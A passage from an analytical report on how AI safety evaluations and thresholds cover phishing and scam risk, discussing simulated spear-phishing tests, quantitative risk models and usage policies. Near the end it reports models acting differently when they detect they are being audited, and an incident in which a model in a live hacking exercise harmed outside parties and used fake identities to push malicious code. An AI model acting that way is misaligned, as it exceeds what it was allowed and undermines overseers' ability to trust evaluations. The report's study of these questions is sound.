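The last row describes a problem that better tests can't solve, since no result could have obliged DeepSeek to do anything.

### Earlier tests that included deception

A predecessor of Meta's scam test, part of the CyberSecEval 3 security tests that the company published in 2024, simulated spear phishing. An AI model received a target's profile and a goal, such as getting the target to download a file, then exchanged messages with a second model playing the target. A third model judged how persuasive the attacker had been. Meta concluded that its Llama 3 405B could automate moderately persuasive spear phishing, about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B.

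The success rates in Meta's report on Llama 3 are a reason to be cautious about such simulations. The judge considered 24% of attempts by the 70B model successful, but only 14% of those by the much larger 405B model. The smaller model may be better at phishing, but the simulated targets or the judge may also have reacted to something that wouldn't matter to a person. Elsewhere in CyberSecEval 3, Meta measured uplift directly by having 62 volunteers attempt hacking exercises with and without AI, but it tested phishing only in simulation.

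Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and derived seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing. It then looked for the stages that take attackers the most time, skill or money, since AI changes an attack most when it removes one of these stages. This method could easily identify research on targets as the bottleneck in spear phishing.

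The benchmark contains 50 challenges in areas such as gathering intelligence, exploiting flaws and developing malware. Gathering intelligence is part of spear phishing, but a self-contained computer exercise cannot reproduce the victim's response. The threat model can therefore include an attack even though the tests leave out its deceptive step.

### Estimating phishing risk from hacking scores

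The same gap affects the most detailed attempt to turn test scores into estimates of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyber attack for SaferAI, a French non-profit. Two of the nine begin with phishing.

They calculate the risk of each kind of attack from four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

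AI can affect all four factors, and the effects multiply. If it raised each factor by 50%, for example, expected harm would be about five times as high. A developer that measured only the chance of success would see a 50% increase.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert reviews. They divided each attack into steps taken from ATT&CK. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Meta also uses Cybench. In BountyBench, models find, exploit and repair real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

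Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the nine attack models. They gave numbers with uncertainty ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. AI models playing experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. The researchers then drew thousands of random combinations of values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of possible harm instead of a single number.

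In the risk models, seven of the nine attacks caused more harm with 2025 AI than without it. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Initial Access was one of the three ATT&CK tactics that gained the most from AI.

That result gives some support for testing deception, but it is weak evidence about phishing itself, because intruders also get in through software flaws and stolen passwords. More importantly, neither benchmark involves deceiving a person, so the experts had to estimate how much a model that could solve a particular hacking task would help a phisher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of social engineering benchmarks as a limitation.

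Hacking scores can be a reasonable guide to a model's usefulness for phishing because models tend to improve at many things at once. A model that solves hard security problems can probably also research an employee and write a good email. But a model can be better at one skill than the other. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 higher for persuasion than for cybersecurity, so an estimate based on hacking scores might have understated its usefulness to phishers.

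The opposite problem arises once models reach the top of a benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is already near the top of Cybench, so a later model has little room to score higher. Even if that model were much better at deceiving people by phone, a risk estimate that depends on Cybench would barely change.

The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but not about quantities, such as how many people would become attackers. The simulated experts usually predicted less uplift. The disagreement about quantities matters for phishing because much of AI's help is in letting attackers make more attempts at lower cost. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

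### Phishing as a network of probabilities

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want thresholds to depend on an estimate of risk that can combine benchmarks, tests by human attackers and data on real crimes. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. New evidence about one fact changes the estimates for the facts that depend on it.

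They apply this to phishing by looking separately at realistic content, targeting, automated infrastructure, the volume of attacks and AI-based defences. To see how such a network works, suppose that an intruder's success in phishing his way into a company depends only on whether his AI model can research targets well and whether the company uses logins that a fake page can't steal.

| | Ordinary logins | Phishing-resistant logins |
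|---|---|---|
| Model researches targets well | 10% | 1% |
| Model researches targets badly | 4% | 0.5% |

Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that the model researches targets well, and that 40% of companies have the better logins. The overall chance that an attempt succeeds is then

0.7 × (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%) + 0.3 × (0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.5%) ≈ 5.3%.

The estimate rises to 6.4% if a test shows that the model researches targets well, and falls to 2.6% if the test shows that it doesn't. The estimate also depends on defences. If 80% of companies have better logins, an attempt with the more capable model succeeds only 2.8% of the time. A capability threshold would treat the model the same way at either level of defence, whereas a risk threshold could change as companies improve their logins.

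A network doesn't replace tests, and one full of guesses can give a precise answer that means little. But unlike a general judgement, it shows where the guesses are. In this example, a developer would see that it hadn't measured how well its model researches people, and that doing so could raise the estimate by about a fifth or cut it by half.

Jackson and colleagues also object that existing thresholds focus too much on novel attacks. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for instance, refers to "novel strategies for cyberattacks", and Anthropic's older policy gave the discovery of novel zero-days as an example. Phishing can do more damage without any new technique if attackers can send more of it at lower cost.

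Developers reasonably argue that defenders are least prepared for attacks they have never seen. That is a reason to test novel attacks first, but it doesn't mean a large increase in familiar ones would be harmless.

### What a developer doesn't do for an untracked risk

When safety assessments don't test for scams, the clearest loss is the chance to act before release, as OpenAI did when it decided to restrict Astra. Someone at a company could still notice that a new model was alarmingly good at scams and argue for a delay, but they would have no agreed standard to cite and would probably be arguing close to the planned release date.

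Specialised safeguards are also organised by these categories. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company automatically sends many flagged queries in these fields to less capable models, so a criminal who asks for an exploit may get an answer from a weaker model. The announced scheme has no equivalent for scams, so a scammer whose request doesn't look like hacking gets an answer from Fable 5.2 itself unless the model refuses.

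Outside experts tend to work on the tracked risks too. Before the release of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past its cyber safeguards, and 10a Labs sent the model more than 6,700 prompts and reported on how it behaved in cyber tasks. Anthropic describes no comparable outside effort to test how well the model could run a scam, though external testers may have covered some of this in other tests.

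Published thresholds also give critics specific decisions to dispute. Mowshowitz calls the final judgements in Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes", but he can still review the evidence, agree with the decision on biological weapons and reject the one on automated research. A reader who suspects that a model makes fraud much easier has no such decision to examine.

Legal reporting requirements have the same limits. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including harm from catastrophic risks as its law defines them. That definition requires so much damage from a single incident that a developer could see thousands of small scams on its service without having to report any of them under this rule.

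### Usage policies and what they cover

Even where no threshold covers these risks, every major developer forbids fraud, phishing and impersonation for criminal purposes in its usage policy, the conditions that customers accept. The policy applies to every model on the developer's service, however capable it is. The developer can ban an account for running a scam without showing that the scam is catastrophic or deciding whether it counts as cyber offense.

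Developers enforce these policies partly by training models to refuse and partly by watching for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Its threat investigators can look at how an account behaves over time, which helps with romance scams. Their September report covers misuse they disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. They say they used each case to improve safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

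Anthropic lists scams and fraud as a separate area of harm from cyber operations. Its report devotes 37 pages to cyber operations, 40 to influence operations and four to scams and fraud. The investigators chose their most notable and novel cases, so these page counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is. The counts suggest that a preference for novelty affects threat reports as well as thresholds, since an ordinary scam that defrauds many people may teach investigators nothing new.

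The main weakness of a usage policy is that the developer usually finds out its model is good at fraud only after fraudsters have started using it. The policy also does nothing about a model running on a criminal's own computer. Banks, telephone companies and police still provide some protection there, because a scammer has to reach his victims and collect the money whichever model he uses. When the deception is meant to gain access, protection falls to the target's own security staff, whose checks on callers are useful whether or not the caller uses AI.

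Usage policies and thresholds work best together. Developers can use reports of actual misuse to decide which abilities to test, and investigators can use test results to learn what to look for in a new model. A company with only a usage policy has the misuse reports but not the test results.

### Why deception is hard to test

A program can score a hacking test. ExploitBench uses one to verify each step of an attack, so Anthropic could score 410 runs without human judges. But whether a lie works depends on the person who hears it, so developers can test this only with people or simulations of them.

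Researchers who test on people have trouble getting consent without spoiling the test, because participants who know that someone will try to deceive them become suspicious. As a compromise, Heiding and colleagues recruited people for a study of marketing emails, and the German university sent its phishing emails as part of staff training. Companies already hire security firms to try to fool their employees, so a developer could test a model the same way, with the employer's agreement, harmless links and an explanation afterwards.

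Fraud is harder to test ethically than deception used to gain access. An employee who gives a tester a password loses nothing once the company resets it. But researchers can't take a stranger's savings and then return them, and weeks of false romance could hurt someone even if no money changed hands. Researchers are therefore limited to small stakes, such as a one-dollar bonus or the installation of a harmless app, and it is hard to tell how people who take those risks would behave if their pension were at stake.

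Sample size is another obstacle. Suppose 1% of people fall for a scam and a new model raises this to 2%, doubling criminals' takings. An experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Anthropic released four major models between late July and early November 2026. Repeating the experiment for each one would be expensive and would probably delay releases, whereas a company can rerun an automated hacking test within days.

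Using simulated victims avoids the consent problems and cost of testing on real people, but it makes the results easy to doubt. For example, Mythos 5.1's score reached the range for a manipulation threshold, but it remained unclear whether the model had crossed it. Models also respond to different arguments than people do, so an attacker that fools a simulated accountant may not fool a real one.

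A model may also notice that the victim in a scam test isn't real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its models' behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% of those for Mythos 5.1, an analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. These audits didn't measure skill at scams, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how such awareness changes behaviour. In a scam test, a model might refuse because it suspects that someone is checking its honesty, or deceive more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt.

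More realistic tests can harm people outside them. In July 2026, Britain's AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. None of those people had agreed to take part in a test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code to the software site GitHub.

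A practical compromise would be to use people to check the simulation instead of testing every model on them. A developer could run one large experiment in which several models of different ability try to deceive both consenting employees and simulated ones. If both versions ranked the models similarly, the simulation would be good enough to screen later models, and only a surprising score would require another experiment with people. The check would be easiest for calls to a help desk, which last minutes and end in a clear result. No ethical experiment could closely reproduce a romance scam that lasts for months, so assessments of those scams will have to rely more on evidence from actual victims and banned accounts.
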